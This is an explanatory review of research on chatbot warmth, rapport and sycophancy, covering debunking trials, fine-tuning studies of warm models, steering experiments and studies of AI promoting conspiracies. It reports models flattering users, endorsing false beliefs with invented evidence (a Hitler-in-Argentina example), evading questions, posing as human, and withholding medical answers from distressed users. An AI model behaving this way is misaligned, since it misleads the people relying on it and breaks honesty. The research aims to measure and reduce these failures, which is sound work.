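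In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, the team that adapted the instructions (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026) found that a chatbot can reduce conspiracy beliefs more when people think it is human. They studied 554 people who believed conspiracy theories about COVID-19. A chatbot debated two groups under the same instructions. One group knew it was a chatbot, and the other believed it was a student, a journalist or a trainee social worker. Belief fell by 7.1 points in the first group and 12.9 in the second, and rose by 0.8 in the control group. People who knew they were talking to a chatbot rated it as less neutral and more of a threat to their freedom and dignity.

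In this experiment, the instructions for the argument stayed the same while people's view of whoever was making it changed, and the effect nearly doubled. This is the strongest sign in these experiments that the relationship between the two sides can affect a correction. However, the researchers excluded 87 people who doubted that their partner was human, and sceptical people may be harder to persuade. They made no similar exclusion in the group that knew about the chatbot. Participants also rated their partner's neutrality after the debate, so those who had changed their minds might have judged the partner more kindly.

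Ballot and colleagues suggest that the two teams' results may differ because health beliefs are more personal, or because people have become more wary of chatbots. The benefit in their experiment seems to have come from perceived neutrality, as the style instructions had removed praise and sympathy. An honest chatbot can't claim to be human, but its developer could try to make it more even-handed.

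### Tailoring to values and other persuasion strategies

An AI might also build rapport by showing that it understands what someone cares about. In the first of two experiments in *Dialogues on Democracy*, Republicans who believed there was fraud in the 2020 election discussed it with an AI. With one group, the AI tailored its arguments to the participant's own claims about fraud. With a second, it also drew on values the participant had described earlier. A third group talked to an AI that called the fraud claims false but was told not to use evidence or reasoning.

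After the conversation, belief that fraud had changed the election result was 3.7 points lower in the first group than in the third, and 2.4 points lower in the group whose values the AI had used. Belief was therefore 1.3 points lower when the AI tailored its arguments to claims alone than when it used values, but the margin of error runs from about 1 point in favour of values to 4 points against them. The experiment was also a weak test of rapport, because the AI was instructed not to make its knowledge of the person's values obvious. Participants may have heard arguments that suited them without feeling any better understood.

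In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) compared persuasion strategies in three experiments with a total of nearly 77,000 British adults. Nineteen language models argued for assigned positions on 707 political issues. In each conversation, the model had one of eight instructions. The simplest, "Be as persuasive as you can", moved opinions by 8.3 percentage points. An instruction to concentrate on facts and evidence moved them by 10.6.

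Two of the strategies, deep canvassing and moral reframing, involved more attention to the listener. Deep canvassing is the method Kalla and Broockman's canvassers used, and moral reframing presents a position in terms of the listener's own moral values. Both did significantly worse than the simple instruction. One reason deep canvassing suits an AI badly may be that an AI has no life of its own to tell true stories about.

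Evidence worked best for the AI, but arguments alone had done nothing for the canvassers. One possible reason is that the canvassers were trying to reduce prejudice, which may depend less on facts than policy opinions do. An AI can also produce far more evidence than a person on a doorstep. When told to use facts, one version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation. Across the strategies Hackenburg and colleagues tested, each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

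However, telling the models to focus on facts made them less accurate. Of that GPT-4o version's claims, 62% were accurate under this instruction, compared with 78% under the others. A developer who replaced warmth with as many facts as possible might therefore get a chatbot that was more persuasive but more often wrong. The errors themselves didn't seem to add persuasiveness, because when the researchers told another model to make facts up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. The models were also arguing for a side whether or not the evidence favoured it. In the original debunking dialogues, where the evidence favoured the AI's side, a fact-checker had found almost no errors.

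### Warm and neutral assistants

No published trial appears to compare a model trained to be warm with a neutral one in conversations with people who hold false beliefs. In the nearest experiment, the researchers instructed the model to be warm and used an invented dispute.

In *Personalized to Persuade*, Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) told 407 people in Britain about Harborview, a fictional city planning to build flood barriers. A group of experts recommended setting money aside for the project's risks. An assistant based on GPT-5.4 then argued that the experts had exaggerated those risks, using the same prepared arguments in every condition. The warm assistant praised the participant's questions ("Great question") and added emojis, while the neutral one did neither. Each assistant also had a version that explained its points with examples from the participant's work, studies or hobbies.

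Without the personal examples, the warm assistant was less persuasive than the neutral one, lowering confidence in the experts by about 7 fewer points on a scale from 0 to 100. With the personal examples, warmth made the assistant an estimated 4 points more persuasive. Adding both warmth and personal examples made the assistant about as persuasive as adding neither. People's decisions hardly differed across conditions. In each one, between 54% and 60% of those who had first approved the budget rejected it after the conversation.

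Yazan and colleagues suggest that praise may have revealed an intention to persuade, and that emojis may have made the assistant seem less competent. The neutral assistant also wasn't cold: participants rated its warmth at 4.5 out of 7. More importantly, participants had no existing beliefs about Harborview's flood barriers to defend, so warmth had little defensiveness to reduce. The result is a reason to be wary of formulaic friendliness, but it doesn't show whether more sincere friendliness would help someone who believes that a vaccine harmed a relative.

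The same team found a different effect in a quiz, where participants agreed with a chatbot's wrong answers more often when it was warm than when it was neutral. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) had 199 people answer six factual questions with one of the two chatbots, which gave wrong answers to three of them. One question was which individual man-eating animal had killed the most people, and the chatbot named either the Champawat tigress, which was correct, or a species of mosquito. Participants could check the answers online and earned a small payment for each question.

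The two experiments are compatible, because the first tested arguments and the second tested bare answers to questions that most people couldn't answer themselves. People who can't judge the content of a claim may rely more on how it is delivered. If so, warmth would increase trust in a chatbot's claims the most when users are least able to notice a mistake, including when the chatbot wrongly agrees with them. One experiment with 199 people is not enough to establish this.

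### Starting, staying and returning

Rapport could increase the number of people who hear a correction, even if it doesn't make the correction more persuasive. Suppose 100 people mention a false belief to a plain chatbot. Forty leave as soon as it disagrees, and the other 60 lower their confidence by 10 points, so the average fall across all 100 is 6 points. If a warm chatbot gave the same correction, only 20 people left, and the other 80 lowered their confidence by the same 10 points, the average fall would be 8 points, which is a third larger.

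The experiments are poorly suited to finding such a benefit, because the researchers paid participants and chose which chatbot each one used. However, in the second experiment in *Just the facts*, 5.1% of people in the debunking dialogue dropped out before the final rating, compared with 2.4% of those who discussed an unrelated topic and 0.8% of those who read the single message. Several rounds of disagreement may drive a few people away, and a developer could keep some of them by making the chatbot's corrections brief.

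In *Dialogues on Democracy*, tailoring arguments to people's values had no consistent effect on dropout. In a chat window, 12.6% of the people whose values the AI used dropped out, compared with 15.1% of those who got arguments about their claims alone. On ordinary survey pages, the rates were 7.1% and 5.8%. Dropout differed more between the two formats than between the two kinds of argument. In Boissin and colleagues' experiment, 47.5% of people who thought they were talking to an expert did not finish, compared with 42.7% of those who thought it was an AI. Some people may be more uncomfortable when a person contradicts them than when an AI does.

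Many people will keep arguing with an AI for longer than they have to. In a study by Hackenburg and colleagues, participants needed only two turns to be paid, but they averaged seven turns and nine minutes. However, they had already signed up for a survey, and the researchers doubt that people would sustain such demanding discussions in ordinary life.

There is less evidence about whether people return to a chatbot. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, researchers made an AI seem politically biased to some participants, who then found it less persuasive and were less willing to use AI again to challenge their opinions (a standardized effect of −0.20). Doubts about a chatbot's good faith can therefore discourage people from returning, but this experiment doesn't show that extra friendliness would bring them back.

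In a pilot described in *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change* (2026), people tried different versions of a chatbot that coached them on exercise. Median ratings for enjoyment and satisfaction were higher for the non-empathetic version than for the empathetic one, which expressed empathy in every message and tended to write longer replies. Tastes varied, and one participant said that the non-empathetic conversation "felt very rote". Empathy might matter more when a chatbot has to tell people that something they believe is false, which an exercise coach rarely has to do.

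The experiments with human speakers give the best reason to expect a benefit. People thought better of Santoro and colleagues' canvassers when they listened well, and in the simulated vaccine consultations, empathy made hesitant people more open to further discussion. These people would plausibly also be more likely to come back. To find out, researchers would have to assign unpaid users to a warm or a plain chatbot, let them come and go freely, and measure everyone's beliefs weeks later, including those of users who left. They would also have to count how often each chatbot endorsed a false belief, because a chatbot that agreed with everyone might keep the most users.

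## Tests of models trained to be warm

In the trials of debunking dialogues, researchers told the AI to disagree, so it had little opportunity to endorse a false belief. Ibrahim and colleagues gave their models no such instruction. They trained five models to write more warmly, asked them questions with known answers and counted the mistakes. The warm models made more mistakes than the originals, especially when the user sounded sad or stated a false belief. The study, which *Nature* published in April 2026, is the best evidence that warmth can make a chatbot less truthful, but it is weaker evidence that warmth must do so, because retraining can make a model less accurate whatever its tone. A later replication suggests that retraining itself explains much of the lost accuracy, at least in small models.

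### Making the models warmer

The researchers started with ShareGPT, a public collection of about 100,000 ChatGPT conversations that users chose to share. They sorted the conversations by type of request (factual, technical, creative and so on) and sampled each type equally, so that the models would not learn to be warm only when, say, writing stories. This gave them 1,617 conversations containing 3,667 replies.

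GPT-4o then rewrote every reply to sound warmer while keeping its meaning and facts. "The capital of Australia is Canberra" might become "What a fun thing to be curious about! The capital of Australia is Canberra." The researchers trained Llama-8b, Llama-70b, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32b and GPT-4o on the warm replies. Warmth rose sharply during the first two passes through the data and then levelled off, so the researchers compared each original model with its version after two passes. Human raters confirmed that the retrained models sounded warmer.

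The researchers took their test questions from four sets that developers often use. They took 500 each from sets on trivia (TriviaQA), common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) and medicine (MedQA), and 125 from a set on conspiracy theories and other disinformation. They reworded the medical exam questions so that the user seemed to be asking about a relative. They asked each question on its own and with a remark about the user's feelings, the user's relationship with the chatbot or the stakes. They then repeated every version with a false belief attached. GPT-4o marked the nearly 440,000 answers, and the researchers checked a sample of its marks against human judgements.

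### The extra mistakes

The original models got between 4% and 35% of the questions wrong, depending on the task. Warmth fine-tuning raised error rates by 8.6 percentage points on medicine, 8.4 on misconceptions, 5.4 on disinformation and 4.9 on trivia. After adjusting for differences between tasks and models, the researchers estimated an average increase of 7.43 points. The difference in error rates between the warm and original models varied with what else the user said.

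| What the user added to the question | Extra errors by the warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.43 |
| A remark about the stakes | 7.42 |
| A remark about their relationship with the chatbot | 6.55 |
| Any of three emotions | 8.87 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| A false belief | 11 |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

Sadness accounts for nearly all of the effect of emotion. The gaps for anger and happiness did not differ significantly from the gap for a bare question. The gap shrank to 5.24 points when users expressed admiration or deference towards the model, so the warm models were not just more compliant with anyone who was nice to them.

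The 11-point gap for false beliefs includes the warm models' general loss of accuracy. Subtracting that loss leaves about 4 points that appear only when the user is wrong. The paper uses 7.43 points as the baseline for the general loss in some comparisons and 6.8 in others, so the remainder is 3.6 or 4.2 points. The full 11 points still matter to the user, who gets a wrong answer even if the model would have given the same one to everyone.

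A gap of that size is hard to make up with better persuasion. In the invented example of two chatbots, the plain one endorsed 5 mistakes in 100 and lowered confidence in a false belief by 10 points per correction. A warm chatbot that endorsed 16 in 100 would have to lower it by about 12 points to do equally well. The experiments that varied rapport mostly found no such gain, although many were too small to rule out a gain of 2 points.

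*Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes and tell people what they want* (Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner, 2026), a press release about the study, gives some examples. In one, a user asks whether Hitler escaped to Argentina in 1945 and adds that they think he did. The original model replies that he killed himself in his Berlin bunker. The warm model suggests they "dive into this intriguing piece of history together" and claims that declassified US documents support the story. Another user asks whether the Moon landings were real, without giving an opinion, and the warm model replies that people have many different views. Because this user stated no belief, the model is evading the question rather than agreeing. A model that avoids contradicting anyone will do badly on questions about misconceptions even when the user doesn't hold them.

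The paper's abstract gives the increase in errors as 10 to 30 percentage points, but none of the averages is above 12.1 points. The paper does not show how the range was derived, and it probably describes particular models in particular conditions. The charts show much larger losses for Qwen-32b than for GPT-4o, for example. The press release gave the range as "between 10 and 30 per cent more mistakes", which would be a relative increase, but the average relative increase was about 60%. Another headline figure, that warm models are about 40% more likely to affirm false beliefs, is also relative. For instance, a rise from 27.5% to 38.5% is an increase of 11 percentage points, or 40% in relative terms.

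### Ruling out other causes

The researchers had to show that warmth caused the errors, rather than some other effect of retraining, so they first checked the models' general ability. The warm models did about as well as the originals on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, except that Llama-8b lost 8.6 points on MMLU. The warm models also refused harmful requests about as often. Most of them had therefore not become less capable overall, but a developer who ran only the standard tests would have missed the errors.

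The warm replies were shorter, averaging 734 characters compared with 877, and shorter replies contained slightly more errors. Each extra 100 characters was associated with 0.32 points fewer errors, so the difference in length explains about half a point. After adjusting for length, the researchers still found an increase of 6.99 points.

In the most informative control, the researchers had the same replies rewritten in a cold style (direct, concise and emotionally neutral) and trained Qwen-32b, Llama-70b and GPT-4o on them. The earlier preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, had included only the first two models in this control. Depending on the condition, the cold models' error rates ranged from 3 percentage points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. They did better than the warm models throughout, and the difference was statistically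 significant in 79% of conditions. This suggests that training on old ChatGPT conversations was not enough by itself to cause the warm models' loss of accuracy.

Finally, the researchers tested the original versions of the same three models with the warmth instructions in the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a chatbot. When users stated a false belief, errors rose by up to 14 points for Qwen-32b and 12 for Llama-70b. But the effect was generally smaller than after training, and less consistent across models and tasks.

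### What the controls leave open

Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge that cold replies differ from warm ones in more than warmth. Cold replies are also more direct, and practice at giving direct answers might improve accuracy enough to hide any damage from the retraining. The researchers could have checked this by training a model on ChatGPT's unmodified replies. The comparison is also less even for GPT-4o, because its cold training was unstable and required a lower learning rate (the size of each adjustment) than its warm training.

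The warm replies may have contained mistakes, too. The researchers compared only 50 of the 3,667 rewrites with the originals. If GPT-4o had softened a correction or dropped a caveat in 2% of the rewrites, the training data would include about 73 flawed replies, and a random sample of 50 would have a 36% chance of missing them all (0.98^50). The models would then have learned from those flaws as well as from the friendly wording.

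The five models all date from 2024 and are a small sample of the ways to build a chatbot, however many questions each one answers. The training rewarded only similarity to the warm replies and did not penalise wrong answers, while chatbot companies may use more elaborate training. Ibrahim and colleagues do not claim that every way of making a model warmer would have the same effect. However, they trained the models on ordinary conversations, and the emotional dialogues that a companion app might use could do more harm. A small company that fine-tunes a finished model into a companion may well use training close to what they tested.

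### Retraining without a change of tone

In *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) ran the missing comparison on three small models, each with about 8 billion parameters. Using 15,870 ShareGPT conversations, they trained one version of each model on ChatGPT's original replies and another on warm rewrites produced with Ibrahim and colleagues' instructions. They also trained a warm version on 4,803 other examples, whose questions closely resembled those in the tests. The table gives the average change in the percentage of correct answers on TriviaQA, TruthfulQA and MedQA.

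| Model | Original replies | Warm rewrites | Warm replies to test-like questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −4.3 | −6.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | −5.7 | −6.3 | −1.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −9.0 | −5.3 | −0.7 |

Training on the original replies lowered the three models' scores by an average of 6.3 points, and training on the warm replies lowered them by 5.9, so these models got worse with or without the change in tone. Shi and colleagues blame a mismatch between ShareGPT's long conversations and the short factual questions in the tests. They write in the abstract that warmth is not the root cause, but in the body of the paper they attribute the losses to both the data and the tone.

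That mismatch can't easily explain the *Nature* result, because the cold models in that study were trained on the same conversations and kept their accuracy. Small models may be easier to damage, since Llama-8b, the smallest of the original five, was the only one that did worse on MMLU. Shi and colleagues also used nearly ten times as many conversations, so any mismatch was more likely to do harm. Retraining a large model on the original replies would settle this, but nobody appears to have published that experiment.

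Shi and colleagues also could not learn much about false agreement. On their sycophancy test, the three models resisted the user's view in only about 4% to 6% of cases before any retraining, so warmth had little room to make them agree more. Their results cast doubt on the general loss of 7.43 points, but much less on the extra loss of about 4 points when users stated a false belief.

The models in the last column of the table seem to have become warmer with almost no loss of accuracy, but they had practised the kinds of question in the tests, and without a neutral version of the same data we can't tell how much the practice helped. They also gained less warmth than models trained on the warm rewrites. On a test of replies to people seeking counselling, Llama's score rose from 3.47 to 4.28 with the warm rewrites, but only to 3.61 with the test-like questions. All three models did worse, by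 9 to 23 points, on a test of whether a model contradicts its own neutral answers when a prompt pressures it to. This test has only 125 questions and its results varied a lot, so the decline is suggestive at most. In a single preliminary run, the researchers also used reinforcement learning to reward a small model for empathy, and its honesty and factual recall fell.

Adding sad, angry, happy or desperate remarks to the questions had little extra effect on the same three tests. Shi and colleagues found that two of the models trained on test-like questions lost about 2 points on average, while the original versions lost about 1, a difference small enough that it could be chance. On a separate test of medical reasoning, the original Llama model's accuracy fell from 43% to 29%, partly because it sometimes pointed upset users to crisis services instead of answering. This shows that a model can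 fail distressed users without agreeing with them, even if it was never trained to be warm.

### Prompts, characters and company tests

The wording of a warm prompt can matter as much as its warmth. When Shi and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini the same general warmth instructions, its trivia accuracy fell from 73% to 62%. A prompt that asked for empathy with emotional content and directness with factual content produced the best trivia score of the eight prompts they tried. With Llama-3.1-8B, the general warmth prompt raised accuracy in mathematics from 39% to 65% but halved it in medical reasoning. The researchers suspect that the mathematics score rose because the long prompt happened to help the model reason, not because the prompt was warm.

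A developer can also have a model play a friendly character. In *Too Nice to Tell the Truth*, Shah, Mishra and Silpasuwanchai (2026) had 13 small models play 275 characters, from confrontational critics to accommodating mediators, and respond to users who gave an opinion and asked for agreement. In nine models, the more agreeable characters agreed with users more often, with correlations of up to 0.87. In the largest model, GPT-OSS 20B, the more agreeable characters agreed less often (a correlation of −0.48).

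Agreeableness is not quite the same as warmth, however. A quarter of the questionnaire used to score the characters was about cooperation, including a preference for avoiding conflict, so it partly measured the behaviour it was supposed to predict. Agreeing with an opinion isn't necessarily an error, either. Most of the models also agreed with users less when playing a character than when acting as a plain assistant. Llama 3.1 8B had an agreement score of 36% as an assistant and averaged 5% in character, and nearly all of its characters, including agreeable ones, scored lower than the assistant.

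OpenAI has reported a counterexample. In August 2025, a few months after withdrawing an overly agreeable version of GPT-4o, the company made GPT-5 friendlier by adding remarks such as "Good question". It said that internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy, according to BGR's *AI Personality Changes*, but its announcement gave no figures. Futurism's *Leave 4o Alone* objected that the company had not explained how praising users' messages differs from sycophancy. A model can praise a question and still answer it correctly, but readers cannot tell how often GPT-5 did so without the test results.

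In December 2025, Anthropic reported a test in which its newer Claude models continued older conversations where an earlier model might have been sycophantic. Haiku 4.5 corrected course appropriately in 37% of the conversations, Sonnet 4.5 in 16.5% and Opus 4.5 in 10%. The company attributes these results to a trade-off between warmth and sycophancy. It had trained Haiku to push back more, which users could find excessive, and had reduced that tendency in Opus. But the models differ in other ways, and a model can push back without being cold. All three also scored 70% to 85% lower for sycophancy than the older Opus 4.1 in simulated conversations, so their ranking on the harder test doesn't mean they were becoming more sycophantic.

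### Scoring warmth and agreement separately

Part of the apparent link between warmth and sycophancy may come from how people judge them. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, people who found a chatbot more empathetic also tended to rate it as more sycophantic (correlation 0.32). Perceived empathy thus accounts for about a tenth of the variation in the sycophancy ratings. A test based on such impressions could rate a chatbot as more sycophantic just because it seemed kind. Ibrahim and colleagues avoided this problem by counting wrong answers.

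*FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) scored each conversation separately for sycophancy and for how well the model acknowledged what the user had shared. It tested eight recent models, including GPT-6-Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, in conversations where a simulated user sent five messages and kept up the pressure. With an ordinary prompt, the models were sycophantic in 26% to 64% of the scenarios designed to test sycophancy. Seven of them failed to acknowledge the user properly in at most 5.5% of the scenarios designed to test acknowledgment. Grok 4.6 was the least sycophantic, but it failed to acknowledge the user properly in 26.4% of those scenarios, the highest rate of the eight.

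A prompt that put accuracy first greatly reduced sycophancy but made the replies colder. For Gemini 3.8 Flash, sycophancy fell from 64.4% to 7.4%, while failures to acknowledge the user rose from 5.5% to 41.8%. The researchers then tested a prompt that asked for both firmness and proportionate warmth on four models. Gemini's sycophancy fell to 24.9%, and it failed to acknowledge the user in only about 1% of scenarios. In the other three models, sycophancy fell by roughly half or more, with no increase in coldness.

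Current models can therefore keep most of their warmth while agreeing much less, although the accuracy prompt produced 5 to 18 points less sycophancy than the balanced one. The researchers tuned the balanced prompt against their own scoring rules, so it may work less well elsewhere. They also made warm models firmer, whereas Ibrahim and colleagues made ordinary models warmer, and success at one doesn't guarantee success at the other. In 94% of the sycophantic failures, the model gave way after its first reply, so a test with one message per question would miss them.

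### Warmth and sycophancy inside a model

Researchers have also looked for warmth and sycophancy in a model's activations, the long lists of numbers it uses to represent text. To find a direction associated with warmth, they average the activations for many warm replies and subtract the average for cold ones. Adding this direction to the activations while the model writes, which is called steering, tends to make its replies warmer. Lambert calls directions for character traits persona vectors. If warmth and sycophancy have separate directions, a developer should be able to increase one without the other.

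*Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* reports this kind of separation between flattery and false agreement. In three models with 4 to 30 billion parameters, steering increased sycophantic agreement without affecting flattery or agreement with users who were right. Steering could also change flattery on its own. Flattery is only one part of warmth, however, so the result may not extend to warmth as a whole.

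Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) tested warmth itself in Llama 2 7B, a 2023 model, in *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs*. To find the model's direction for warmth, they used pairs of very warm and very cold replies that stated the same facts and disagreed to the same degree. They then measured how often the model preferred the sycophantic answer on one set of questions and the warm answer on another.

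| Steering | Sycophantic answers | Warm answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.0% | 61.5% |
| More warmth | 84.5% | 66.0% |
| Less sycophancy | 46.0% | 26.5% |
| Both | 51.5% | 30.0% |
| Both, with the overlap removed | 51.5% | 43.0% |

Steering the model toward warmth did not increase sycophancy. But the model already preferred the sycophantic answer 85% of the time, and the steering made it only slightly warmer, so this is weak evidence that the traits are independent. Steering it away from sycophancy more than halved the share of warm answers. The directions for warmth and sycophancy overlap, so moving away from one also means moving away from the other. Mathematically removing the overlap restored only some of the warmth. Ogasawara and colleagues conclude that the traits are also connected in ways that a single direction can't capture.

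Other studies suggest that the overlap may not be mainly about kindness. *Sycophancy as compositions of Atomic Psychometric Traits* (2025) compared the direction for sycophancy with those for several personality traits in very small models, and found the closest match with extraversion. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) reduced sycophancy in two models by steering them towards the role of a sceptic or a judge. The best role worked 68% as well as a purpose-built direction in one model and 98% as well in the other. Neither role introduced errors on a set of 16 facts, but the paper does not test whether the replies became colder.

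Steering results don't always carry over from one model to another. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) found no direction that controlled capitulation, but *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* reports one in larger models. Strong steering can also spoil a model's replies, so *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) had to limit the steering strength.

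Persona vectors could still help explain the *Nature* result. Lambert describes a way to estimate, before training, how far each example would push a model towards a trait such as sycophancy. Researchers could apply it to all 3,667 warm rewrites instead of reading 50 of them. If a few rewrites accounted for most of the push, careless rewriting would be the likely cause, and a developer could remove those examples. If nearly every rewrite pushed the model a little towards agreement, the friendly wording itself would be the more likely cause.

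## What agreement by an AI does to people

Researchers who tested warm models counted how often a model endorsed a false belief, but did not measure how the endorsement affected the reader. In the invented example of two chatbots, an endorsement raised a user's confidence in a mistake by 5 points, and the warm chatbot did slightly better than the plain one. If an endorsement raised confidence by more than 7 points, the warm chatbot would do worse, even though its corrections are a fifth more effective.

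In experiments on users, an AI that argues for a false belief and offers evidence can move people toward it about as far as a debunking dialogue moves them away. Agreement without evidence seems to change beliefs less, but people enjoy it, so a chatbot that misleads them can still get high ratings.

### An AI that argues for a conspiracy theory

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello and colleagues ran four experiments with 3,996 American adults. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their confidence in it between 25 and 75 out of 100. The researchers randomly assigned them to an AI that argued for the theory or one that argued against it. The instructions allowed the AI to invent evidence in every experiment except the third.

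When the standard version of GPT-4o argued for the theory, belief rose by 11.9 points, and when it argued against the theory, belief fell by 12.9. A version without the usual safeguards had about the same effects, so the safeguards made little difference. In that experiment, 16% of people who heard the case against their theory moved at least 40 points towards the AI's position, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. Debunking therefore produced large changes of mind more often, though its average effect was about the same.

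One participant was unsure whether the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour. Their confidence rose from 49 to 99 after GPT-4o argued that it does, then fell to 10 after another copy of the model corrected the false claims in a second conversation. On average, such corrections left participants' belief about 3 points lower than before the first conversation. The damage is therefore reversible, but ordinary users don't get a follow-up conversation that corrects the false claims.

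In the first experiment, people rated the AI that misled them by arguing for the theory as more collaborative than the one that argued against it. The average scores were 0.83 and 0.41 on a scale from −2 (adversarial) to 2 (collaborative). People also thought the misleading AI's arguments were stronger, and their trust in AI rose by 0.52 points on a seven-point scale, compared with 0.37 after debunking. The second experiment produced similar ratings, although the difference in trust was not quite significant. However, the paper also reports that across all four experiments people rated the debunking AI higher overall, by 0.23 standard deviations. This is hard to reconcile with the first two experiments, and the main text does not explain it. The results show that people can think well of an AI that misleads them, but not that they generally prefer one.

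In the third experiment, the researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate claims. Arguing for the theory now raised belief by only 4.55 points, while arguing against it still lowered belief by 10.98. The share of false claims made in favour of the theories fell from 23% to 6%. In about 15% of conversations where it was supposed to promote a theory, the AI did not do so, and often argued against the theory as it set out the facts. In the rest, it could still mislead people by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out context.

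The participants in this experiment were recruited separately from those in the second and were about eleven years younger on average, so the comparison between the two experiments is not randomised. But debunking worked about as well in both groups, which makes it less likely that the age difference explains the result.

The fourth experiment tested newer models, which were again allowed to invent evidence. When told to promote the theory, GPT-5.2 argued against it in 62.5% of conversations and declined to argue for it in another 15.6%. Belief in that group fell by 14 points. Three models from other companies mostly followed the instruction and raised belief by 16 to 23 points. Developers can evidently build a model that resists such instructions, but most of these developers had not.

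A sycophantic chatbot hasn't been told to persuade anyone, and it may agree in one sentence and move on, so these figures are closer to a worst case than to the harm from an ordinary sycophantic reply. But an ordinary reply can also include invented evidence, as the warm model's reply about Hitler and Argentina did.

### One-sided facts and validation

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) tested whether facts or validation does more to entrench people's views. In three experiments with 3,285 participants, people discussed political issues with a chatbot that affirmed or challenged their views. A control group talked about cats and dogs. *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025) reports that the affirming chatbot made attitudes 2.68 percentage points more extreme and 4.04 points more certain. GPT-4o with no special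 instructions did not significantly increase extremity.

The third experiment had 1,183 participants, according to *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026). Some chatbots offered facts, while others only affirmed or disagreed. When the chatbots offered facts, people who talked to the affirming one ended up with more extreme attitudes than people who talked to the challenging one. Without facts, there was no such difference. How much people enjoyed the conversation, by contrast, depended on validation.

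This is fairly good news for a developer who wants a warm chatbot, because the part people enjoyed was separate from the part that moved their attitudes. But the opinions were about subjects such as gun control, and an extreme opinion is not necessarily a false belief. People also considered the affirming chatbots unbiased and the challenging ones highly biased, so those who talked to an affirming chatbot were unlikely to notice that they had heard only one side.

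### Advice about quarrels

People also ask chatbots whether they have behaved badly, and if a chatbot wrongly says no, someone else may not get an apology they are owed. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first measured how often 11 models affirmed what users had done. On 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum whose readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the models affirmed the writer's actions in 51% of cases. When users described doing something harmful, such as copying a former supervisor's signature onto a document, the models affirmed it in 47% of cases.

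The paper's headline figure is that models affirmed users 49% more often than people did. This is probably a difference in percentage points, though the wording suggests a relative increase. The paper gives 48% for ordinary requests for advice, 51% for the Reddit posts and 47% for the harmful acts, which average 49%. People affirmed the user in 39% of the ordinary requests, so if the differences are in percentage points, the models did so in about 87%.

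In two of the three experiments that followed, 1,605 people imagined being in the wrong in a dispute and read an AI's reply. In the third, 800 people discussed a real quarrel of their own with an AI for eight turns. The AI either endorsed what they had done or disapproved of it. On seven-point scales, people whose AI endorsed their side of a real quarrel felt 1.04 points more in the right than those whose AI disapproved, and were 0.49 points less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. Cheng and colleagues also found that, in letters to the other person, half of the participants the AI had agreed with apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of those it had criticised.

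Cheng and colleagues did not include a neutral AI for comparison, partly because people tended to read neutral replies as agreement. Some of the difference they found may therefore come from the benefit of hearing criticism rather than the harm of hearing agreement. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, did compare an agreeable AI with a neutral one, in an additional experiment with 1,099 people. After one conversation about a conflict, the agreeable AI had not made people blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. When a user is in the wrong, though, the AI may well have to either agree or correct them, and Cheng and colleagues measured the difference between the effects of those two responses.

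One of the experiments on imagined disputes, with 804 people, also varied tone separately from agreement. Some replies sounded friendly and human, and others neutral and machine-like. Tone had no significant effect on how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends, whether or not the reply agreed with them.

Agreement increased trust in the AI's integrity less when the reply was warm than when it was neutral. Warmth may have made criticism easier to accept or agreement seem less sincere. The result was only just statistically significant, so it needs repeating before developers rely on it.

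### Chatbots that only go along with the user

In most of these experiments, researchers told the AI to take a side. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) shows how a chatbot could mislead people without taking a side or making a false statement.

The study's 557 participants tried to discover the rule behind the numbers 2, 4, 6. The rule was that all the numbers were even, but many people guess something narrower, such as even numbers going up by two. A chatbot that picks examples to fit this guess might offer 8, 10, 12. This example is accurate because it fits the real rule, but it also makes the narrower guess look right.

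Suppose a player thinks that the narrow rule and the real rule are equally likely, and that three random even numbers have a one-in-ten chance of going up by two. After seeing 8, 10, 12, the player should raise their confidence in the narrow rule from 50% to 91% (1 ÷ 1.1), and after another such example to 99%. This reasoning is sound if the chatbot chooses its examples at random. But if it chooses them to suit the player's guess, it would have offered the same examples under either rule, so they are not evidence for either one.

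Batista and Griffiths gave one group a GPT-5.1 chatbot with no instructions about which examples to choose. Only 5.9% of the group found the rule, and their average confidence rose by 5.4 points over three rounds. In a group that saw random even numbers, 29.5% found the rule, and average confidence fell by 56.8 points.

It's less clear that sycophancy caused the difference. The chatbot might have offered tidy sequences such as 8, 10, 12 even without a player's guess, and the researchers did not test this. Another version, told to validate players enthusiastically, had a discovery rate of 11.8%, so more validation did not obviously make things worse. Either way, the players became more confident without getting closer to the answer.

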